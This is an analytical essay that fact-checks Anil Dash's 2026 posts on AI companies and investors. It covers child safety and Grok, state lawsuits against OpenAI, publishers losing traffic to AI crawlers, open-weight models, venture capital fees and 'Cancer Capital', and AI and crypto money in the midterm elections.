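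Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is not on Davies's list, and he doesn't fit well with the claim that these leaders all support the administration. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* describes his disputes with Sacks, who regarded Anthropic as one of the "AI doomers". Tangermann's *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad* recounts that Trump later ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for killer drones. Dash also accuses the AI leaders of "open bribery". Davies documents donations to the inauguration fund, including $1 million each from Altman personally and from Google. Those gifts may have bought goodwill, but donating to an inauguration is legal and isn't by itself bribery.

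### What Dash asked readers to do

Since he expected nothing from Washington, Dash turned to employers and schools. *Taking action against AI harms* (Dash, 2026) gives a script for employees whose companies post on X. The employee asks a manager, copying human resources, whether the job really requires using a site where child abuse imagery has appeared, and how to report any such material. The questions are polite, but once they are in writing, the company has to explicitly accept the risk or leave X. Engineers can similarly file a bug report against any plan to connect a product to Grok.

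Dash advises parents to talk to schools only about child safety, because administrators tend to dismiss arguments about copyright, jobs or the environment. He also prepares answers to likely objections. If a school proposes a trial of ChatGPT, for instance, he suggests that parents ask who will pay to monitor every pupil's use.

Dash says others have proved that these tactics work, but he names no employer or school where they have worked. The workplace script suits the frightened employees he described in 2025, since asking human resources about a legal duty is safer than denouncing a technology the boss favours. The next day, in *Talking through the tech reckoning* (Dash, 2026), he acknowledged that he might be "an imperfect messenger" for the cause.

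### Did anyone hold the companies to account?

Dash had written that AI's leaders know there will be "no punishments or accountability" if their products cause harm. In the same post, he expected states and foreign governments to try to hold them accountable, but thought their remedies would take too long to protect children in the meantime. His prediction about governments has held up much better than the first.

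Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. More than a dozen private suits are also under way. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

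Republicans run Florida, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, lobbied at Mar-a-Lago against Sacks's policies. Both facts fit poorly with Dash's portrayal of the party as entirely controlled by the industry.

In Europe, a ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission had opened an investigation into Grok in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. In December Vergnolle still called that investigation a stress test for the law, and she asked whether Europe needs new AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The EU fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks before the Grok scandal.

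The federal government has mostly sided with the companies, as Dash said. In September 2026 the Justice Department backed Musk's attempt to annul that fine. Cook and Chan (2026) note in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that this was its second intervention for a Musk company in three months. In July the department had moved to join a lawsuit in which the civil rights group NAACP and others accuse xAI of illegally running dozens of gas turbines to power a data centre.

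Trump had also signed an order in December 2025 instructing the department to challenge state AI laws that it considers "onerous". OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Trump specified that the federal law he wanted in place of state rules should leave state child-safety protections alone. Virginia and Oregon are in any case suing under general consumer-protection statutes, not AI laws.

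Federal rules on this subject were not "impossible" to pass. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The act gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress had passed no comparable law on general AI safety by October 2026, when The Next Web reported on a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording after safety advocates objected.

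The companies have faced investigations, lawsuits and new laws, though the state cases filed in the autumn are only weeks old and could take years. X's January rule is the clearest evidence that law matters, because it blocked the images where they were illegal, while Americans could still make them in the Grok app.

### "Endgame for the Open Web"

In late March, Dash widened his accusations from children to the internet. Dash (2026) opens *Endgame for the Open Web* by asking readers to imagine Altman holding a knife to the throat of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. He defines the open web as a system in which anyone can publish with free tools and public standards, without asking permission. He argues that the richest men in technology are trying to control or destroy what remains of it, and that what happens in 2026 will determine whether it survives.

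The strongest part describes how AI has broken the bargain in which publishers let search engines copy their pages in exchange for readers. AI companies' bots copy the pages too, but chatbots answer questions without sending many people to the source. Dash describes bots that hit a site half a million times for every visitor they send. He says traffic to technology publications has fallen by more than 50%, and for some by more than 90%. Publishers respond with paywalls and block even the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, so readers lose access to material that no AI company has touched.

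Dash writes that after Musk closed free access to Twitter's data, researchers stalled or abandoned over 60% of their projects on the platform. Musk also created Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Dash describes as full of "extremist hate content" and designed to draw readers, money and contributors away from Wikipedia. But Dash attributes Wikipedia's loss of human visitors to AI platforms that use its articles to answer questions, so Grokipedia's effect is unclear.

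Dash says none of this is "a coordinated conspiracy, because it doesn't need to be", since the tycoons all have the same goals. This is a better theory than the one behind "VC Qanon", because it doesn't depend on anybody's state of mind. An AI company saves money by taking text without paying for it, whatever its rivals do or its owner believes about Wikipedia. But the same reasoning undercuts the image of the knife, because if ordinary cost-cutting is enough to ruin publishers, the companies don't have to want to destroy the open web.

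Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, made a related objection three days later. Downes (2026) agrees that there is evidence for everything Dash lists, but finds him vague about who is attacking whom. He says many abusive crawlers belong to "much smaller players" and not to billionaires. He offers no figures, but if he is right, weakening the largest companies would leave much of the problem in place, and publishers would still need rules that bind every crawler.

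### Altman's answer on power

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's house with a petrol bomb. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man, who they say then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill the people there. The Decoder reported that fear of human extinction from AI had probably motivated him. Altman published a post that afternoon about the attack, his critics and the control of AI.

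Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that he welcomed good-faith criticism, but he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". His view of power was close to Dash's. He compared controlling very advanced AI to holding Tolkien's ring, which corrupts whoever has it. His solution was to share the technology widely "and for no one to have the ring". He said that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power" (quoted in PC Gamer), and that he wanted the democratic process to remain more powerful than companies.

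Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* condemned the violence and agreed with much of this, but questioned whether Altman could ask for calm when the public was taking him at his word. In 2015 he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and in 2023 he had signed the extinction letter. The column, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also compared Altman's respect for democracy with OpenAI's lobbying. The company had opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI, which the governor vetoed, and had pressed the EU to weaken its AI Act.

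OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability when people use its models to cause serious harm, provided that it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Lobbying is part of the democratic process, as Platformer concedes, and a company may sincerely think a bill is bad. But Altman's principle requires that someone outside OpenAI be able to hold it responsible, and under the bill, people who suffered such harm could no longer win a lawsuit by showing only that the company had been careless.

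## June to October 2026: investors' money, and Dash's plan to weaken the largest AI companies

By June 2026, Dash had accused the largest AI companies of harming children and wrecking the open web, and he expected little help from Washington. In *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*, Dash (2026) proposed taking business away from these companies with "a lot of different little AIs from little responsible players" instead of a single rival to ChatGPT. Communities would build these tools for their own needs and answer for them over time. Trump's officials had just suspended access to Anthropic's newest product, and Dash thought users shouldn't have to depend on quarrels among billionaires. He suspected that many such tools existed unnoticed, though he named none.

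### The plan in four steps

Eight days later, Dash published *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*, in which he rated the progress of each step himself.

| Step | What would change | Dash's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open interfaces | People reach AI through free apps that communities build and the big companies don't control | Good |
| Easy switching | These apps send each request to whichever provider is cheaper or better | Good |
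| Free models | People move their work to models that cost only what the servers cost | Okay |
| Taking anger seriously | Developers build tools that meet the critics' objections, for instance by using creators' work only with consent | "This one's going to be tough" |

The first two steps are meant to prevent lock-in. A company that owns the app can keep a user's history and settings there, which makes it inconvenient to leave and lets the company raise its prices. With an independent app, the user can change provider without learning anything new. Dash says businesses already demand this.

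One of Dash's own small projects shows the limits of these two steps. In July he released a free text file of instructions that helps LLM tools "like Claude" produce better business documents. Anyone can use the file with another tool, but people who use it with Claude are still Anthropic's customers. Open interfaces and easy switching make the largest companies compete with one another, which should lower prices, but only the free models would take business away from them.

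### Where the free models come from

The free models Dash describes are mostly open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. He says they follow a pattern of "frontier minus six", trailing the best commercial models by about six months. That was still roughly right for models on public sale in December 2026, when the best open-weight models were some months behind. But the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is wider.

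Dash calls these models "non-commercial", which is misleading because the best ones come from Chinese companies, including very large ones such as Alibaba. A community can download such a model, adapt it and keep it for good, and nobody can raise the price afterwards. But the community can't afford to train the next model itself, so if the Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, Dash's communities would fall further behind every month.

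Running the models is also a problem. Dash puts the cost at "the price of keeping a few servers running", and a small model will run on a good laptop. But the strongest open-weight models need several specialised chips, which most organisations would have to rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business. Google is part of what Dash calls Big AI, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. A community that gives up ChatGPT for a free model could therefore end up paying one of OpenAI's owners. This doesn't defeat the plan, because customers can move the same model to a smaller host, but Big AI would still collect some of the money.

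Free models are also hard to reconcile with Dash's case against Grok. X could block Grok from undressing real people in images because the images came from X's own servers, and regulators knew whom to pressure. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can remove its safeguards, and its maker can't recall the copies. Dash wants communities to be accountable for their tools, but he doesn't explain who would enforce that, or who would pay damages if a volunteer project's chatbot harmed a child.

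The plan could make AI cheaper and give users more choice of companies, but it would not give communities control over the most capable models.

### Why shaming users fails

Many of AI's critics prefer to shame people who use it. Dash argued in August, in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI*, that this can't work because Silicon Valley has already "priced the costs of shame" into its plans. An embarrassed user brings in as much money as a proud one. People apologise for still being on Facebook but keep using it. The #DeleteUber campaign early in Trump's first term frightened Uber's leaders for a while, until the company adapted and most people forgot why they had been angry. In September he wrote that Meta, too, relies on people losing interest after each scandal.

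Dash cites no business plan or internal document showing that anyone calculated the cost of shame. His Uber example also suggests that shame can work briefly, when it makes customers leave. His general point is still persuasive, because a company loses nothing when its customers feel bad but stay.

His alternative is to offer people something better. He admires a video in which Zohran Mamdani, now New York's mayor, asked Trump voters in the Bronx what they needed, without arguing with them. Dash would likewise ask people who make AI slop whether they'd prefer tools that helped them make something amazing, and he doesn't think anybody would say no. But people who say they want something better don't always switch to it. Facebook's users have had alternatives for years, some of which Dash championed, and most of them stayed. AI is more promising because people stay on Facebook largely for their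 friends, but can change chatbots on their own.

### "Cancer Capital" and the 2% fee

In September, Dash turned from the AI companies to their investors. In *VC isn't VC anymore*, Dash (2026) coined "Cancer Capital" for the few giant investment firms that he says have outgrown venture capital and answer to no one. The term compares them to cells that a body needs in small numbers but that kill it by growing without limit. His main example is Andreessen Horowitz.

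He explains the firms' independence by pointing to the yearly fee they charge their investors, often 2% of the money they manage. At that rate, a firm managing $50 billion collects $1 billion a year whether the companies it funds succeed or fail, so it can make its partners rich by getting bigger. A firm managing $100 million collects only $2 million, which has to cover salaries and rent, so its partners get rich only if their investments do well.

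Dash goes too far when he says that such firms are no longer exposed to the risk in their investments "at all". Firms also typically keep about 20% of the profits. If a $50 billion portfolio gained 10% in a year, that share would be worth another $1 billion, so half of the firm's income would still depend on results. A firm whose investments do badly will also have trouble raising its next fund and collecting the fees from it.

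Dash is right that money has become concentrated. Harrison (2026), who writes a newsletter on investing, reports in *The McDonaldization of Venture Capital* that Andreessen Horowitz alone raised more than 20% of American venture capital this year. Dash thinks the industry is now a machine for "dismantling democracy and civil society". Harrison has a less sinister explanation. He thinks each decision was perfectly rational but that together they produced something irrational. The fee arithmetic supports him, since a firm would want to grow to earn more fees even if its partners had no interest in politics.

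### What changed in 2019

Dash also claims that the giants are no longer legally venture capital firms, and that this makes them "unaccountable to markets, founders, or the law". Firms that manage only venture capital funds don't have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. But each of their funds may put no more than 20% of its money into anything other than shares bought directly from private companies. Public stocks, crypto tokens and shares bought from a founder all count towards that 20%. Andreessen Horowitz registered with the SEC as an investment adviser in 2019, which freed it from the limit, as Dash says.

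But it increased the firm's legal obligations. A registered adviser must appoint a compliance officer, publish more about its business and conflicts of interest, and open its books to SEC examiners. Exempt firms file a shorter form, and the SEC rarely examines them. Dash therefore has the legal effect backwards. But the SEC's rules are meant to protect people who invest in the funds. They do little for founders and still allow the firm to spend on congressional elections.

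Those rules clearly cover one practice Dash describes, in which a firm sells its stake in a startup from one of its funds to another at a higher price. The first fund can then book a profit even if the startup has never earned anything. The money comes from investors in the second fund, who may include pension funds, and they lose money if the price was too high. The firm has a legal duty to both funds. Dash gives no example of a firm that broke it.

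### From Microsoft to Project Prometheus

The series' second post, *Cancer Capital* (Dash, 2026), compares two companies to show how much less funding now depends on business results. Microsoft first took venture capital in 1981, raising $1 million when it was six years old and earning $17 million a year. Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI company for manufacturing, started in November 2025 with $6.2 billion in seed money, the earliest stage of funding. Seven months later, when it had 150 employees and, according to Dash, no products or customers, it raised another $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion.

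Dash notes that Prometheus's first round was 6,200 times Microsoft's. American consumer prices have risen about 3.6-fold since 1981, so the multiple is closer to 1,700 after inflation. That is still enormous, but he is comparing two extremes. Microsoft had paying customers from the start and hardly needed investors, while companies developing advanced AI must buy expensive chips before they have anything to sell. Prometheus's round was also unusually large for an AI startup. The other two giant seed rounds Dash mentions, for AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, were each about $1 billion.

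His own career provides a fairer comparison. In 2003, shortly after the dot-com crash, his employer raised $600,000 in its first round (about $1.1 million in today's money), roughly what it earned that year. The median Series A, usually a startup's first large round after the seed stage, is now nearly $20 million according to the industry report he cites, or about 18 times the inflation-adjusted amount his employer raised.

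Dash then makes a mistake with the same figure. He raised $30 million for Glitch in 2018, and says that such a round is now "below the average for startups overall". But $30 million is 50% more than the median, so most startups raise less. The mean could be above $30 million, because a few huge rounds would pull it up, though Dash doesn't give a mean. Adjusted for inflation, his $30 million would be about $39 million today.

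The error doesn't affect his larger point. He says that "seed" used to describe a stage in a company's life and now describes "a relationship between an investor and somebody's résumé". A startup that can spend billions before it has any customers answers only to its investors for years, while one that depends on sales has to please its customers.

### The charge of collusion

In the third post, also titled *Cancer Capital*, Dash (2026) accuses major investment firms of routinely colluding against founders. Investors have long refused to sign confidentiality agreements before a pitch. Dash considers that harmless when a firm also refuses to invest in two competitors, because it then has little use for a rival's secrets. He says the major firms no longer refuse to do so. Every startup that reaches a valuation of about $100 million has to pitch to them, so they see the finances and plans of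 every company in a market. They may also hold board seats at several competitors.

Dash says founders he knows would find that an investor already knew details of their business before they had presented them. Some investors openly said they had discussed the startup with another firm. He distinguishes this from syndication, in which several firms invest together with the founder's consent.

He also makes a much more serious accusation, that firms have turned founders down and then paid someone else to copy their ideas. He says this has happened to several founders and that evidence he has seen leaves him "100% convinced". He says nobody will go on the record because they fear for their careers. As with the silent founders of 2023, the fear is plausible, but readers can't check the story because Dash names no firm, founder or copied company.

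The milder charge is easier to believe, since investors have reasons to gossip. Gossip alone isn't necessarily illegal collusion, which would require something like an agreement not to bid against each other. Dash says the gossip gets founders worse terms, but he describes no deal in which that happened, and a firm that hears a rival praise a startup might offer more. He also says investors were sharing notes years ago, before the giants took over, so the giants' size can't be the original cause.

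In the one official action he cites, the Justice Department pushed a dozen directors off nine company boards because the overlaps between the boards were illegal. That shows that regulators can act against conflicts of interest among investors, but it isn't evidence of what happens in pitch meetings.

### Dash's remedies

Dash advises founders to avoid venture capital if they can, and notes that some startups now need less of it because LLMs help them build products cheaply. He advises those who do pitch to withhold their most sensitive numbers until an investor commits, and to compare notes with other founders. He cautions against relying even on decent smaller firms, because a successful startup may later need money from one of the largest.

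Two of Dash's remedies target the largest AI companies. He wants state regulators to use laws against collusion and anticompetitive conduct, because he considers the federal government too corrupt to act. The regulators would need named witnesses or documents, which his post lacks but which they can demand.

He also wants public pension funds to divest from the giants. They usually commit their money for about ten years, so they can't easily leave an existing investment fund, but they can decline to join the next one. That would reduce the fees that Dash says protect the firms from failure. Pension trustees have a duty to their members, though, and would find it hard to turn down a firm with excellent returns because of its politics.

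In his November post *NYC's venture capitalists need to love themselves*, Dash (2026) asked New York's investors to stop acting as "feeder funds" that find promising startups and pass them on to the same few Californian firms. He called refusing "the simplest thing in the world", but it is harder than that if, as he says in the same post, a handful of firms control most of the money for later rounds. A New York investor who refuses to deal with them has to find the money elsewhere or keep the company small. Dash might accept keeping it small, since his stated ambition is for companies worth hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than Prometheus.

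### $115.3 million and the midterm elections

Dash's best-documented charge against Andreessen Horowitz is about its political spending. He reports that the firm and its two founders had put $115.3 million into the 2026 midterms, up from $63 million in 2024, and that no other billionaire donor had given as much. RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026), which reproduces a *New York Times* analysis from August, gives the same figure. George and Alex Soros came next with $103.7 million. Musk had given $90.5 million but had reportedly authorised at least $100 million more, so he may since have overtaken the firm.

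Dash also says the firm accounts for over 20% of political contributions from crypto and AI companies. His source is the writer Molly White, whose tracker, *Tech Influence Watch*, has since recorded $526.6 million from the two industries. The August figure alone would be 22% of that total.

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation of AI and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has publicly accused the firm of "political infiltration" of AI policy. Dash says such criticism is rare because the firm is "notoriously vindictive" towards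 people it considers disloyal. Unlike O'Farrell, the founders who told Dash about copied ideas did not put their names to their criticism.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the other races were in safe seats, where the candidates they backed would have won anyway.

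The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, also calculated that about half of the $154.5 million spent by Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, had backed losing candidates. In Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general election race, two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

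Most of these losses may have had little to do with AI. It was a good year for Democrats, and crypto super PACs spent $125.5 million helping Republicans but only $45 million helping Democrats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The ballot measures are more direct evidence of how voters feel about the AI industry. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of the 41 measures.

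The industry did better in primaries, where fewer people vote. White counts $48.5 million in crypto spending on competitive primaries and runoffs, including $30.8 million that backed winners. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law. He lost, even though Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give the industry a friendlier legislator.

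Dash wrote in September that Cancer Capital answers to "no market, no regulators, and no voters". Voters can't remove an investor, but they defeated many of the candidates that investors' money supported. White argues that crypto super PACs get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and that this fear should now weaken. In October, even Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

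Two weeks after the election, Dash (2026), in *The new robber barons aren’t ready for the fight*, predicted an extreme backlash against tech's leaders. He had warned in 2016 that they would come to be seen like the oil and steel barons of the past, whom the public admired until they faced the consequences of their abuses. He now attributes the backlash to the tycoons' politics, their cronyism and the loss of, by his count, close to a million tech jobs. The data centre votes suggest that he is right about the anger. They also give local voters a way to slow the companies down without relying on Washington or a better chatbot.
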